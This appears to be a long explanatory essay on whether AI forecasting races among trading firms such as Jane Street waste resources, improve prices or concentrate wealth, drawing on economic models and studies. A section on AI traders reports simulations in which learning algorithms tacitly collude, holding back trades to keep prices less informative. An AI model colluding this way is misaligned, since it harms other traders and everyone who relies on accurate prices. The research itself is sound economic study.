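Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, has a more compact model. "Epiplexity" is the structure in data that a learner with limited computing power can extract and reuse. Each firm chooses a rate g at which to expand its computing power, and its payoff is

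R(g − ḡ) − c(g) − D(ḡ)S

where ḡ is the average rate across all firms. R is the gain from growing faster than average and c is the cost. The last term is the loss that a firm suffers as rivals with more computing power uncover its stock of private patterns, S.

When a firm speeds up, it also raises the average a little, so it captures only (N − 1)/N of the benefit of a lead, the same fraction as in the contest. Speeding up also makes patterns lose value faster, but the firm bears only 1/N of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. All the firms end up choosing the same rate, so none gains a lead and all their patterns lose value faster.

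If the firms could cooperate, they would stop racing for position unless the extra computing power produced discoveries of value to society. That exception matters because the model counts no benefit to anyone other than the firms. R depends only on the gap between firms, so if every firm's forecasts became twice as good, none would earn anything extra. The model therefore shows what happens if firms race purely for position, but critics and defenders of forecasting disagree about whether they do.

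Noguer i Alonso suggests that machine learning has increased the revenue of firms that sell computing power and data, while informed traders' total excess returns have stayed roughly level. Measurements confirming this would be strong evidence for the pessimistic view, but the paper is theoretical and gives no figures for the claim.

Meng and Chen doubt that firms could escape the race for long by looking for patterns their rivals have missed. They argue that the best data are available to all institutions, that managers feel safer with proven methods, and that AI systems can copy a new idea within days.

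Noguer i Alonso also expects firms to crowd into the most attractive patterns, but by the paper's formulas, the loss can be small. Suppose one pattern is worth twice as much as another, and each firm's profit from either would fall by three-quarters if every firm used it. About 78% of firms would choose the better pattern, but their total profit would be highest if 64% did. Crowding would leave total profit less than 2% below that maximum.

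### Where forecasting differs from speed

In the speed race, everyone can read the same public price, and the winner reacts to it first. Forecasters also share much of their data, such as company reports, but they differ in what they can learn from it, and some have unusual data. Jane Street, a large New York trading firm, has been making more use of sources such as satellite images, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*. If the fastest trading firm disappeared, the next fastest would correct the price microseconds later, but the price might stay wrong until the predicted event happened if the only firm with a particular forecast disappeared.

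Only one firm can accept an outdated quote, but several can profit from the same forecast if they trade before the price has fully adjusted. Firms with different forecasts may barely compete, but identical forecasts are more of a problem. Noguer i Alonso draws on earlier theory in which a trader who has information no one else has trades patiently, while several traders with the same information rush to trade first and quickly use up the profit. If many firms rented the same AI model, the forecasting contest could turn back into a race for speed.

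The prize in forecasting is also less stable than the prize in the speed race, where the profit from each price gap between Chicago and New York stayed at about $4 as the race accelerated. The forecasting prize shrinks when prices come to reflect what the models predict, and Shimao finds that upgrades lose value as rivals catch up. The prize grows when new models can predict things nobody could predict before. Spending in the contest rises and falls in proportion to the prize.

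Finally, a lead of a few microseconds can decide a speed race, but luck can hide a small difference in forecasting skill until firms have made many bets. Suppose one firm's model predicts the direction of prices correctly 52% of the time and another's 51%. After each has made 100 independent bets, the better model has only about a 53% chance of having made more correct calls. After 10,000 bets, the chance is 92%, but the weaker firm may be making money too.

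The contest can include this by making a firm's share of the prize depend on xʳ instead of x, where a lower r means that extra spending makes less difference. Total spending by N firms competing for a prize V is then rV(N − 1)/N. If r is one half, a firm that spends four times as much as a rival gets only twice the share, and ten firms spend 45 of a prize of 100 instead of 90.

The race for better forecasts therefore looks milder than the race for speed in most respects. The two are most alike when firms run similar models on the same public data to predict prices a few seconds or minutes ahead.

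### What trading firms spend on AI

Jane Street has made some of the largest known commitments. In April 2026 it agreed to spend about $6 billion on AI computing from the cloud company CoreWeave and bought $1 billion of its shares, according to CoreWeave (2026). In September, ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Jane Street would also pay Crusoe, another cloud company, about $13 billion over five years.

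Jane Street runs tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips on which most companies train AI models, and expects to have hundreds of thousands before long. Citing Bloomberg, 杨 reports in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* that the firm is also considering building its own data centres with 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity. It would use them to train models to predict asset prices, among other purposes.

Its competitors are expanding too. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, says it has more than 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024. McMurray, who compiled this and other firms' figures in October 2026, adds that Hudson River Trading has built a fjord-cooled data centre inside a Norwegian mountain. Hudson River and Optiver are also building AI laboratories. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (2026) describes similar investment in laboratories and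 academic research across the industry. PYMNTS's *Wintermute Eyes $1 Billion AI Investment in Shift From Crypto* (2026) reports that Wintermute, a London firm known for trading cryptocurrencies, plans to put $1 billion into high-frequency trading and AI data centres.

Cheaper chips may not reduce these bills. According to McMurray, Citadel Securities, another large trading firm, says Google's custom chips are four times as powerful as GPUs and cost 30% less. In the contest, firms would spend the same total and buy more computing power with it, because the price of computing does not appear in the formula.

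These sums are large compared with the prize in the speed race, which is around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. If the CoreWeave agreement also lasts five years, Jane Street's two contracts will cost $3.8 billion a year. But Jane Street earned a record $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, according to 杨, so the contracts would cost only about 10% of that. By comparison, ten equal firms in the standard contest spend 90% of what they take in, and even two firms spend half.

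The comparison is rough because forecasting also requires expensive staff and much of Jane Street's revenue comes from market making. Still, computing costs alone are far below the value of the prize. This may be because the race is at an early stage or because Jane Street has few comparable rivals.

A large computing bill doesn't prove waste. CoreWeave's profit on the contract is a transfer, and the shares are an asset that Jane Street can sell. Society gives up chips, electricity and researchers that other industries could use. In return it may get narrower spreads and more accurate prices, or very little. Jane Street's explanation of the deal is consistent with both outcomes. The firm said that its models would help "make markets more efficient", and that the computing power would let its researchers "move at the pace our competitive business demands".

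## The view that better forecasts repay their cost through better prices

Jane Street's claim that its models will make markets more efficient rests on an old argument that prices help even people who never trade. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could ever collect it, but that prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, even though most of them never hear about the mine.

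A trader who forecasts a tin shortage and buys early raises the price, which helps manufacturers by prompting them to economize sooner. Defenders of forecasting firms can therefore accept that trading profits come from other traders, while arguing that everyone else gets more accurate prices in return.

### Why research has to pay

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave the argument its modern form in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose share prices already reflected everything that research could reveal. A trader who spent $300,000 on a forecasting system would then do no better than one who just looked at the price. Everyone would stop paying for research, and prices would stop reflecting it. The first trader to start again could then make large profits from information no one else had. Neither situation can last, so prices settle in between, with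 errors just large enough for research to cover its cost.

This works only because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Their orders also move the price, so nobody can infer the researchers' conclusions exactly from it.

In the model, a trader can pay c to learn part of what determines a share's payoff. Let V₁ be the variance of the payoff for someone who has done the research, and V₂ the larger variance for someone who sees only the price. If a measures how much traders dislike risk, and some but not all of them do the research, then in equilibrium

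c = ln(V₂/V₁) / 2a

The right-hand side is the value of research to a trader, which depends on how much it reveals beyond what the price already does. Suppose a × c is 0.1. Then people who rely on the price face 22% more variance than those who do the research. If research becomes half as expensive, the gap falls to about 11%. AI that makes forecasting cheaper should therefore make prices more accurate, which is the best theoretical argument for using it.

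The formula also implies that spending on research can rise without making prices more accurate, because the amount of unrelated trading does not appear in it. If a wave of amateur investors doubles that trading, there is more money to win from them, so more traders pay for research until the price is exactly as accurate as it was before.

Grossman and Stiglitz also did not show that accurate prices are worth what they cost. Researchers' profits compensate them for making prices informative, but the size of those profits does not depend on how much manufacturers save on tin.

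Some evidence suggests that trading profits go to the people whose information improves prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Informed traders were a small minority, but only they earned the profits one would expect from being informed, and markets that included them forecast better. However, the same paper cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

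Cheap analysis may also produce more mistakes. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) warns that AI systems can cheaply test vast numbers of patterns, some of which will look convincing by chance. If many systems trade on the same false pattern, their orders can move prices enough to make the pattern seem real for a while.

### What companies do with prices

Suppose a company is considering a battery factory that costs $100 million. The factory will be worth $130 million if demand for batteries holds up and nothing if demand fades. The managers think there is an 80% chance that it will hold up, so they expect to gain $4 million on average, and they build. If they could reliably tell from battery makers' share prices whether demand would hold up, they would build only when it would, and gain $24 million on average. Accurate prices would be worth $20 million to this one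 company.

Prices affect other decisions too. A company whose shares are too expensive can raise money for projects that don't deserve it, and one whose shares are too cheap may give up good ones. Lenders look at a borrower's share price when they set terms. Companies pay managers partly in shares, so a manager has more reason to make an investment that pays off in five years if the share price rises when the investment is made. Takeover bidders look for companies whose low share prices suggest bad management.

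*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) measured how share prices affect takeovers. To isolate price changes unrelated to a company's prospects, it used mutual funds that had to sell shares because customers were withdrawing money. These sales push prices down whether or not the companies are in trouble. A fall in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile raised the chance of a takeover by about seven percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 6%. Bidders therefore respond to prices even when the prices are wrong, so pricing errors affect which companies are taken over. The study doesn't show how much the economy would gain if prices became slightly more accurate.

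Whether better forecasts repay their cost through better prices depends partly on whether those prices contain anything decision-makers don't already know. Managers usually know their own company's sales before any trader does, so even an excellent forecast of next quarter's earnings may give them no new information. They are more likely to learn from prices about competitors, customers and the wider economy. An AI forecast based on public records is also less useful to a company that can run a similar model itself. Shimao develops this point by separating new information from shared analysis.

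### Kurlat's estimate of the social share

In *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, Kurlat (2016) estimated how much of what financial experts earn is a gain to society. The estimates cover venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, and the banks that underwrite junk bonds, vouching for risky companies' debt before investors buy it.

In his model, sellers know whether their asset is good or bad, but buyers can only partly tell, so the bad assets lower the price of all of them. Some owners of good assets then refuse to sell, even though the assets would be worth more to a buyer. A buyer with more expertise rejects more bad assets and gets a better portfolio, which is the private gain. The expert buys more good assets in their place, which also raises the price and persuades a few more owners of good assets to sell. The social gain is the value those extra sales create.

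Kurlat showed that the ratio of social to private gain, for a little more expertise, is

r = η(1 − (1 − f)/α)

Here f is the fraction of purchased assets that turn out to be bad, α is what buyers get back per dollar invested, and η is the percentage increase in sales of good assets when buyers have 1% more money.

The bracket is the value created by one more good sale, as a fraction of the asset's value. If a good asset is worth V and every asset sells for p, buyers get back α = (1 − f)V/p per dollar, so p/V = (1 − f)/α. The owner who is barely willing to sell values the asset at p, so the sale creates V − p.

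| | α | f | Value created by one more good sale | η | r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Venture capital | 1.26 | 0.65–0.66 | 72–73% | 0.89–1.14 | 0.64–0.83 |
| Junk bonds, main estimate | 1.046 | 0.09 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.15 |

For venture capital, Kurlat took the inputs from earlier research. For junk bonds, he used the 1990 collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a bank with more than 40% of the market, to see how sales responded when money left. His ratios ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, depending on which period around the collapse he used. In the published version, Kurlat (2019) put the ratio at 0.16.

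Firms spend until the last dollar earns them just a dollar, so a ratio of 0.15 means the last dollar spent on judging junk bonds destroys 85 cents of value. In venture capital, the loss is between 17 and 36 cents.

These figures don't show that either industry is harmful overall, because earlier spending may have created far more value than it cost. They also don't show how much smaller the industries should be. If the cost of improving expertise rises steeply, firms may have close to the right amount of expertise even though the ratio is low.

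The data also have weaknesses. Drexel failed during a recession, which could have reduced bond sales anyway, and money tends to flow into venture capital when prospects are good. Kurlat left out the wider effects of each deal. For example, a startup may invent something that other companies copy, or a junk bond may finance a buyout meant mainly to save tax. He also assumed that funding a bad company wastes no resources. If it does, expertise is worth more than he estimated.

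The result also depends on what kind of mistakes buyers make. In the main model, they sometimes accept bad assets. In an online appendix, Kurlat considered buyers who overlook good ones instead, and found that the ratio could be above or below 1, with no clear way to measure it. An AI system that finds good companies everyone else has missed would fit the appendix better than the main model.

The ratio for a firm like Jane Street is hard to estimate. Venture capitalists and underwriters help decide which companies get new money. A firm that trades existing shares affects those decisions only through share prices, which suggests its ratio is lower. But Kurlat's model leaves out the benefit to outsiders who use prices to make their own decisions, which is the main benefit defenders of forecasting have in mind.

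### Fast algorithms and slow research

Defenders of forecasting also have to show that better trading technology makes prices more informative. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, found the opposite for algorithmic trading. He used data on 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock in one quarter) to examine how much information had reached prices before companies' scheduled announcements. If traders have done their research, most of the price change should come before the announcement, with only a small jump on the day.

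Prices contained 9% to 13% less information for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, up to a month before the announcement.

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument may explain this. An investor who has spent weeks studying a company needs time to buy a large position. If fast algorithms detect the first few orders and buy ahead of the rest, the price rises before the investor has finished. The investor then earns less from the research, so fewer investors do it. This is compatible with Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan's finding that fast traders push prices in the right direction over a few seconds, because algorithms can move information into prices faster while reducing how much information people collect.

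This may affect companies' decisions. In a Duke University doctoral dissertation, Yan (2019) found that when there is more algorithmic trading, companies' investment follows their share prices less closely and their operating performance later gets worse. Yan attributes this to algorithms crowding out research, which leaves managers less to learn from prices. The results are consistent with Weller's findings, although other changes at these companies could also have contributed.

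A defender can answer that an AI forecaster is like an investor who does research. A system that predicts earnings a month ahead adds information to prices, and fast algorithms reduce its profits too. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites theoretical work by Dugast and Foucault (2025) in which more abundant data makes prices more informative. This reply is fair, but the same firm may also use a model that predicts prices by recognizing other investors' orders, which takes the reward for research from the people who did it.

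### AI traders that learn to hold back

Even well-informed AI traders may keep their information out of prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which AI traders learned to do this without communicating.

Suppose a share trades at $100, two traders know that it is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches $108, and each makes $16,000. If they cooperate, each buys 3,000, the price stops at $106, and each makes $18,000. But either could cheat by buying 4,500, which would earn the cheater $20,250 and leave the other with $13,500. Cooperation therefore normally needs a threat of punishment.

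In this example, competition makes the price more accurate. A single trader with the forecast would buy 6,000 shares and move the price only to $106. Five competing traders with it would move the price to $110, and eleven would move it to $111. The money a second firm spends to copy a forecast is therefore not entirely wasted if someone outside the market can use the more accurate price.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning algorithms, which try different order sizes, keep a running score for each, and increasingly choose the one with the best score. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, and the main experiments had two AI traders. When there was little unrelated trading to hide each algorithm's trades from the other, the algorithms traded cautiously and responded to unusual price moves with a short burst of aggressive trading. Their profits were about 10% above the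 competitive level, close to the 12.5% that full cooperation earns in the example.

When unrelated trading was heavy, the algorithms held back for another reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An algorithm stops trying a large order if bad luck gives it a terrible score, but if good luck gives the order too high a score, the algorithm keeps using it and soon corrects the error. Luck affects aggressive orders most, so the algorithms tend to stop using them. In both cases, more collusion made prices less informative and trading more expensive.

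Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement or intent. That may matter to a court, but a company reading the share price still sees $106 instead of $108.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, raised a more important objection. They copied a simulated market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat, and observed how its rival responded. In the standard trading game, the rival of a Q-learning cheater did not respond, and cheating was profitable. When there was little unrelated trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. The algorithms were holding back mainly because they had learned badly, and the bias disappeared when they could also learn from orders they had not placed. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, traded at about the competitive level without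 special training.

If holding back is a mistake, a firm with a better algorithm can profit by trading more, which moves the price closer to the asset's true value. Competition between capable firms should gradually eliminate the problem, whereas a threat of punishment could sustain it indefinitely. However, firms may all make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can cope with traders' errors when the errors are independent, but AI traders built on similar data or the same model may make the same errors.

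Other simulations are more favourable to AI. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) placed AI traders in a simulated market based on ten American stocks and designed to prevent collusion. The AI traders made prices more efficient and trading easier. With many AI traders, the improvement was smaller than perfectly rational traders would have achieved, because each one's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from.

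All these results come from simulations, so they show what could happen but not how often. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that his team had found "one potential adverse effect" and that judging AI's overall effect on prices would require broader research.

### Months and milliseconds

Asking how early prices become accurate resolves much of the disagreement about the value of accurate prices. Suppose the battery company has started building and spends $5 million a month. Demand will fade, and the managers will stop as soon as the share prices of battery makers fall. A forecast that moves those prices a month earlier saves $5 million, and one that moves them a day earlier saves about $170,000. Moving them a millisecond earlier would save a fifth of a cent, even if the managers could stop work instantly.

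The trader earns the same profit per share however short the forecast's lead, as in the speed race. The argument that better prices justify the cost of forecasting is therefore strong when forecasts affect prices months before a decision, but very weak for the fastest trading. For leads in between, it depends on whether anyone can still use the price to make a decision, like the farmers who had a day left to replant.

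A forecast made months ahead improves prices only if the price also reflects it well ahead of the event. That is less likely if only one trader has the forecast, because a trader without rivals can buy slowly.

Firms may not choose the forecasts that are most useful to others. A trader with $10 million who makes 0.1% a day from next-day forecasts earns $2.5 million over 250 trading days. If the same trader buys an undervalued share and waits a year for a 10% correction, the profit is only $1 million, although the longer-term forecast is far more likely to help someone outside the market. But short-term strategies can absorb only so much money before a firm's own orders wipe out the profit, so a firm with a lot of capital eventually has to make longer-term forecasts.

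## The view that the advantage shrinks as rivals catch up

In the earlier example of two firms splitting $1 million, both bought a better forecasting system for $300,000, because it was worth $500,000 to each regardless of what the other did. But the second upgrade may be worth less than the first. When the first firm trades on its forecasts, its orders move the price, and the rival can learn from the price for free. If this cuts the value of the second upgrade to $280,000, the rival keeps its old system and the race stops after one purchase.

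Meng and Chen also expect profits to shrink as AI spreads, but they think firms will respond by spending more. Shimao gives the most detailed explanation of why firms might spend less.

### Two kinds of information in a price

In Shimao's model, many small investors trade an asset in a series of auctions. Each sees the public record and has an imperfect private clue about current conditions. An advanced algorithm extracts more information from the record than a basic one, which uses only part of it. Investors base how much they buy on their forecast and how certain they are of it. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, trading unrelated to these forecasts keeps the price from revealing everything investors know.

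Suppose a company's profit depends on a pattern hidden in its published accounts and on new orders that only a few investors have heard about. The share price reflects both. An investor with the advanced algorithm has already found the pattern, so the price is useful only for what it reveals about the orders. An investor with the basic algorithm also learns something about the pattern, without doing the analysis. Shimao separates the two kinds of information like this:

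I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

θ is the condition investors want to know about, p is the price, F is what the basic algorithm extracts from the public record, and U is what the advanced one extracts. I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another for someone who already knows what is listed after the bar. The left-hand side is how much the basic investor learns from the price. The first term on the right is new information, which even the advanced investor would learn from the price. The bracket is shared analysis, or how much of the advanced algorithm's lead disappears once both investors have seen the price.

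As more investors adopt the advanced algorithm, the price reflects the hidden pattern more and private clues less. An investor who can already infer strong sales from the accounts has less reason to react to good news from a supplier. In one of Shimao's examples, upgrading makes an investor's forecast respond 60% less to a private clue. The investor is also more certain of the forecast, so trades in larger amounts, but still buys only half as many shares in response to the clue as before.

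### The value of the next upgrade

An investor who is deciding whether to upgrade can already see the price, so an upgrade is worth only what it adds to that. Shimao's formula is

value of extra computation = I(payoff; M | p, s, F) / a

where M is the extra material that the advanced algorithm extracts, s is the investor's own clue, and a is how much the investor dislikes risk. With normally distributed payoffs and clues, this equals ln(V₂/V₁)/2a, the same expression that Grossman and Stiglitz used for the value of research. V₂ is now the variance of the payoff for an investor with the basic algorithm, and V₁ is the variance with the advanced one, after looking at the price in both cases.

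In one illustration, the basic investor faces 38% more variance than the advanced one. If the price then becomes more useful to the basic investor and less useful to the advanced one, so that the gap falls to 11%, the upgrade loses two-thirds of its value.

The value of upgrading could also rise as more investors upgrade. This would happen if rivals' trading made the price harder for basic investors to interpret but no harder for advanced ones. Shimao proves that the value falls in a simple market when only a few investors have upgraded. The evidence on wider adoption comes from two simulated markets.

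In one market, every algorithm makes the best forecast it can from the data it uses, and Shimao calculates the resulting prices exactly. In the other, small neural networks learn to forecast from the prices that their own trading has produced. In both, a group of investors who make up 55% of the market switch from the basic algorithm to the advanced one:

| Change after the switch | Calculated market | Neural-network market |
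|---|---:|---:|
| Value of an upgrade | 0.0233 to 0.0102 (−56%) | 0.0213 to 0.0119 (−44%) |
| What the price adds for a basic observer | +36% | +12% |
| What the price adds for an advanced observer | −13% | −7% |
| Precision of private information in the price | −16% | −8% |

The values are in the model's own units of money, before subtracting the cost of computing. In the example of the two firms, a 44% fall would cut the value of an upgrade from $500,000 to $280,000. An upgrade still has value in both markets, so whether the race stops depends on what the upgrade costs.

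Shimao repeated the calculation with 180 different settings. In the 147 cases that reached a usable equilibrium, the value of an upgrade fell, basic observers learned more from the price, and advanced observers learned less. The neural-network results are averages of only three training runs, although the value of an upgrade fell in all three. Even the larger network has only 4,260 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. The networks' trading rules were still changing after twelve rounds of retraining, so it is unclear where such a market would settle.

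### Earnings forecasts and a fictional research note

Shimao also tested part of the argument on 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies from 2018 to 2025. Two statistical models predicted how far a company's next quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. The simple model used 14 facts about each company's accounts and past share performance. The more flexible one used 54, including much longer histories. Shimao then gave both models the current share price, the company's market value and the latest month's return.

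These three figures reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%, closing about 16% of the gap between the two. The improvements are small, but the difference between them is statistically clear and remained when Shimao used more recent quarterly accounts. Current prices can therefore replace some analysis in real markets.

This doesn't show that AI trading put the analysis into prices, because the data don't identify which investors used AI. When companies announced their earnings, share prices also reacted much less to the part of the surprise that only the richer model had predicted than to the part it had missed. Traders may already have known about the predictable part, or it may have mattered less to the companies' value. Shimao detected no price movement in the predicted direction during the weeks before the announcements.

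A separate experiment compared two language models from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Each received anonymous financial data for 50 company-quarters and a fictional note from independent researchers predicting good or bad earnings. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the note. Without the returns, they moved about 3% less. This is consistent with the newer model extracting more from the public data, which would leave less for the note to add.

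But the evidence for that explanation is weak. Both models responded more strongly to the note when they had the past returns, whereas a forecaster who had learned something from the returns should have responded less. In an earlier trial with 20 other cases, most of the difference between the models remained when Shimao swapped in another company's returns. The past returns also did not help a statistical model predict earnings in the 50 cases. The experiment shows that the two models weigh a private clue differently, but it does not show that better analysis is the reason.

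### ChatGPT and the headlines

An older study, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023), offers some evidence that a real forecasting advantage faded over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The paper first appeared in April 2023, and revisions up to October 2025 extended the data to May 2024. The main results come from an early version of GPT-4 and cover headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 onward. That model's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not include the price movements being forecast.

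Lopez-Lira and Tang constructed a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares with news GPT-4 classified as good and sold shares with news it classified as bad. For overnight news, the portfolio as a whole gained from the market's first reaction on 93% of days. Nobody could have profited from this, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened.

But prices kept drifting in the same direction for about two days. Trading at the next opening and closing the position at the end of the day earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, and about three-quarters of this came from bad news. The drift was more than five times as strong for small companies as for others. Prices reflected earnings reports and clinical trial results almost at once, but took longer to reflect company insiders' share dealings and presentations at healthcare conferences.

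Small companies' shares are expensive to trade, which helps explain why the drift survived. The strategy still earned more than 300% over the whole period if each purchase and sale together cost 0.05%, but it was unprofitable at 0.20%.

The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with how much they fluctuate, fell steadily:

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---:|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
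| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' use of language models made prices adjust faster, but they call the evidence "suggestive" and accept that other market changes could have contributed. The timing doesn't fit very well either, because much of the decline happened before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Some trading firms may have been using other language models before then, and a ratio based on a single quarter is not very reliable. The decline after 2022 fits the explanation better.

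Even if the spread of AI did cause the decline, this would show only that one old strategy had become less profitable. The firms using it may have responded by cutting their budgets, or by buying better models and looking for another strategy.

### AI traders that have only prices to learn from

Copying can also eliminate profits when nobody upgrades. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, presented July 2026) develops a theoretical model of this. In the model, human traders have private clues, while AI traders have none and learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell at each price.

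The AI traders start with different strategies but all end up with the best strategy for a trader who knows only the price. As the number of AI traders grows, the profit each one earns falls toward zero.

The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders. They combine their own clues with what they infer from the price, and they trade less aggressively because they expect the AI traders to learn from the price. The least sophisticated humans use their clues correctly but ignore the price. AI traders earn more than these humans only when there is little random trading and the clues are moderately accurate. If the clues are very accurate, the humans do well without using the price, and if the clues are very poor, the price contains too little information for the AI traders to learn from.

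The humans win in the model because it assumes that AI traders have no private information. Real trading firms often have unusual data of their own, so they are more like the model's sophisticated humans. The result is better understood as a limit on how much any trader, human or machine, can profit from reading prices alone.

Real AI agents may also be worse at reading prices than these models assume. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* treats the agents' ability to infer what other traders know from their orders as an open question. If agents do this badly, a firm with an older system can't rely on prices to supply the information it lacks.

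### Why firms might keep spending

A less valuable upgrade can still be worth buying if it gets cheaper. If the better system costs $300,000 and the second upgrade is worth $280,000, only one firm upgrades. If the cost falls to $250,000, both firms upgrade, and total spending rises from $300,000 to $500,000. Shimao similarly notes that whether an arms race develops also depends on computing costs, the upgrades available and how investors respond.

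New generations of AI create another difficulty for this view. Shimao's simulations compare two fixed algorithms, and the better one loses value as more investors adopt it. When a still better algorithm comes out, nobody has it yet and prices reflect none of its analysis, so its first buyers may gain as much as the first buyers of the previous generation did. The simulations therefore don't show that successive generations become less valuable.

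A firm that falls behind may also lose business. Investors in Shimao's auctions can make their orders depend on the price, so they benefit from rivals' analysis before they trade. A market maker has to quote a price first, and often learns what a better-informed rival knows only by losing money to it. Firms that post quotes for others to accept could therefore still need to upgrade after most rivals have done so. So could a fund manager whose clients want the latest technology.

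These models assume competition, which is their biggest limitation for the question of exclusive access. Each investor in Shimao's model is too small to affect the price, so none has a reason to trade slowly to hide what it knows. A sole owner of the best system does have a reason to, like the single informed trader in the earlier example, who moved the price only to $106 when five would have moved it to $110. Rivals who cannot obtain the system can then catch up only by learning from the price, which reflects less of the system's analysis.

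A few firms with similar systems might not share much more of the gains with other traders if their systems learn to trade less aggressively, as AI traders did in some simulations. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, shared learning mistakes can lead to this restraint even in efficient markets.

### What retraining does to prices

A slower race might save money while making prices less useful. In the market Shimao models, the precision of private information in the price starts at 2.47. It falls to 2.26 when some investors first use the advanced algorithm, and to 2.07 after everyone has retrained on the new prices.

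Most of the second fall comes from investors who never upgraded. Precision drops to 1.99 if only they retrain, but stays at about 2.27 if only the upgraded investors do. The price now gives basic investors more information, so they rely more on it and less on their own clues. This reliance lets a firm avoid paying for an upgrade, but it also means that fewer of those clues reach the price.

A company that runs its own AI on the same public data learns little from the analysis reflected in a price. It needs the new information in the price, and there is less of it. A race that slows in this way may be less wasteful because firms spend less on it, but its benefits may also be smaller.

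### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that a given forecast will earn less as more firms make it, so the declining returns from reading headlines fit either one. They differ on how much firms lose by not upgrading, and on what happens to spending:

| What to measure | If the advantage shrinks | If the race is wasteful |
|---|---|---|
| Profit gap between firms with and without a given system, as more firms adopt it | Narrows | Stays as wide or widens |
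| Firms that skip an upgrade | Many, and most stay in business | Few, and they lose business or leave |
| Forecasting costs as a share of trading profits before those costs | Level off or fall once most rivals have upgraded | Rise towards about 50% with two equal rivals, or 90% with ten |
| How much more current prices help a simple forecast than a sophisticated one | Increases as AI spreads | No clear prediction |

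The profit gap is the most direct test of this view. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 over time to check for a different problem, and found that GPT-4 performed better in the later part of the period. If this means that its lead over GPT-3.5 grew while language models were spreading, it is some evidence against the idea that better models lose their advantage. But the portfolios were hypothetical, and the period ended in May 2024.

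Shimao's earnings data offer a rough version of the last test. Adding current prices helped the simple model most in 2022, before most investors had access to ChatGPT. It helped less in 2023 and 2024, then more again in 2025, so there is no clear trend.

The spending test will take longer because Jane Street's rivals are still building their systems. If Jane Street's computing costs keep rising as a share of its trading revenue after those rivals catch up, that would favour the pessimistic view.

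An interruption in access could provide better evidence, as bad weather did for microwave links. Meng and Chen mention research that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study how AI affects financial decisions. If some trading firms lost a widely used system while their rivals kept it, their losses would show how much they needed it. Small losses would suggest that firms could get most of the analysis from prices, while large losses would suggest that they had to keep up with their rivals. If one firm's lead stayed wide for years and its rivals did not spend much to close it, neither view would fit, and the most likely explanation would be that the rivals had no way to catch up.

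## The view that the advantage concentrates wealth

If rivals cannot catch up with the best forecasting system, its owner could win money from other traders for years while spending little. This would concentrate wealth in a few hands, and people often confuse such concentration with waste.

A forecasting advantage can concentrate wealth while wasting very little. Suppose a trader finds a nearly free way to forecast crop failures and wins $1 million a month from thousands of farms, funds and market makers. The forecast uses almost no resources, but it makes one person $12 million a year richer. Now suppose ten equal firms compete for the same $1 million a month in the standard contest model. Together they use up $900,000 of computing power and labour a month, and each clears only $10,000, so most of the prize is wasted and no firm gets very rich.

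When the prize is a pure transfer, the firms keep whatever they don't spend. A lead therefore reduces waste and increases concentration. If one of two firms gets three times as much forecasting out of each dollar, it wins three-quarters of the prize and keeps nine-sixteenths after costs:

| Competitors for a prize of 100 | Total spending | Profit of the leading firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten equal firms | 90 | 1 |
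| Two equal firms | 50 | 25 |
| Two firms, one three times as efficient | 37.5 | 56.25 |
| One firm with exclusive access to a system that costs 5 | 5 | 95 |

A rule that stopped rivals from buying better systems would both save resources and protect the leader's profits. Waste and concentration can also occur together, as in London's speed races, where six firms won most of the prize but still paid for expensive equipment.

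### Why the rich buy more information

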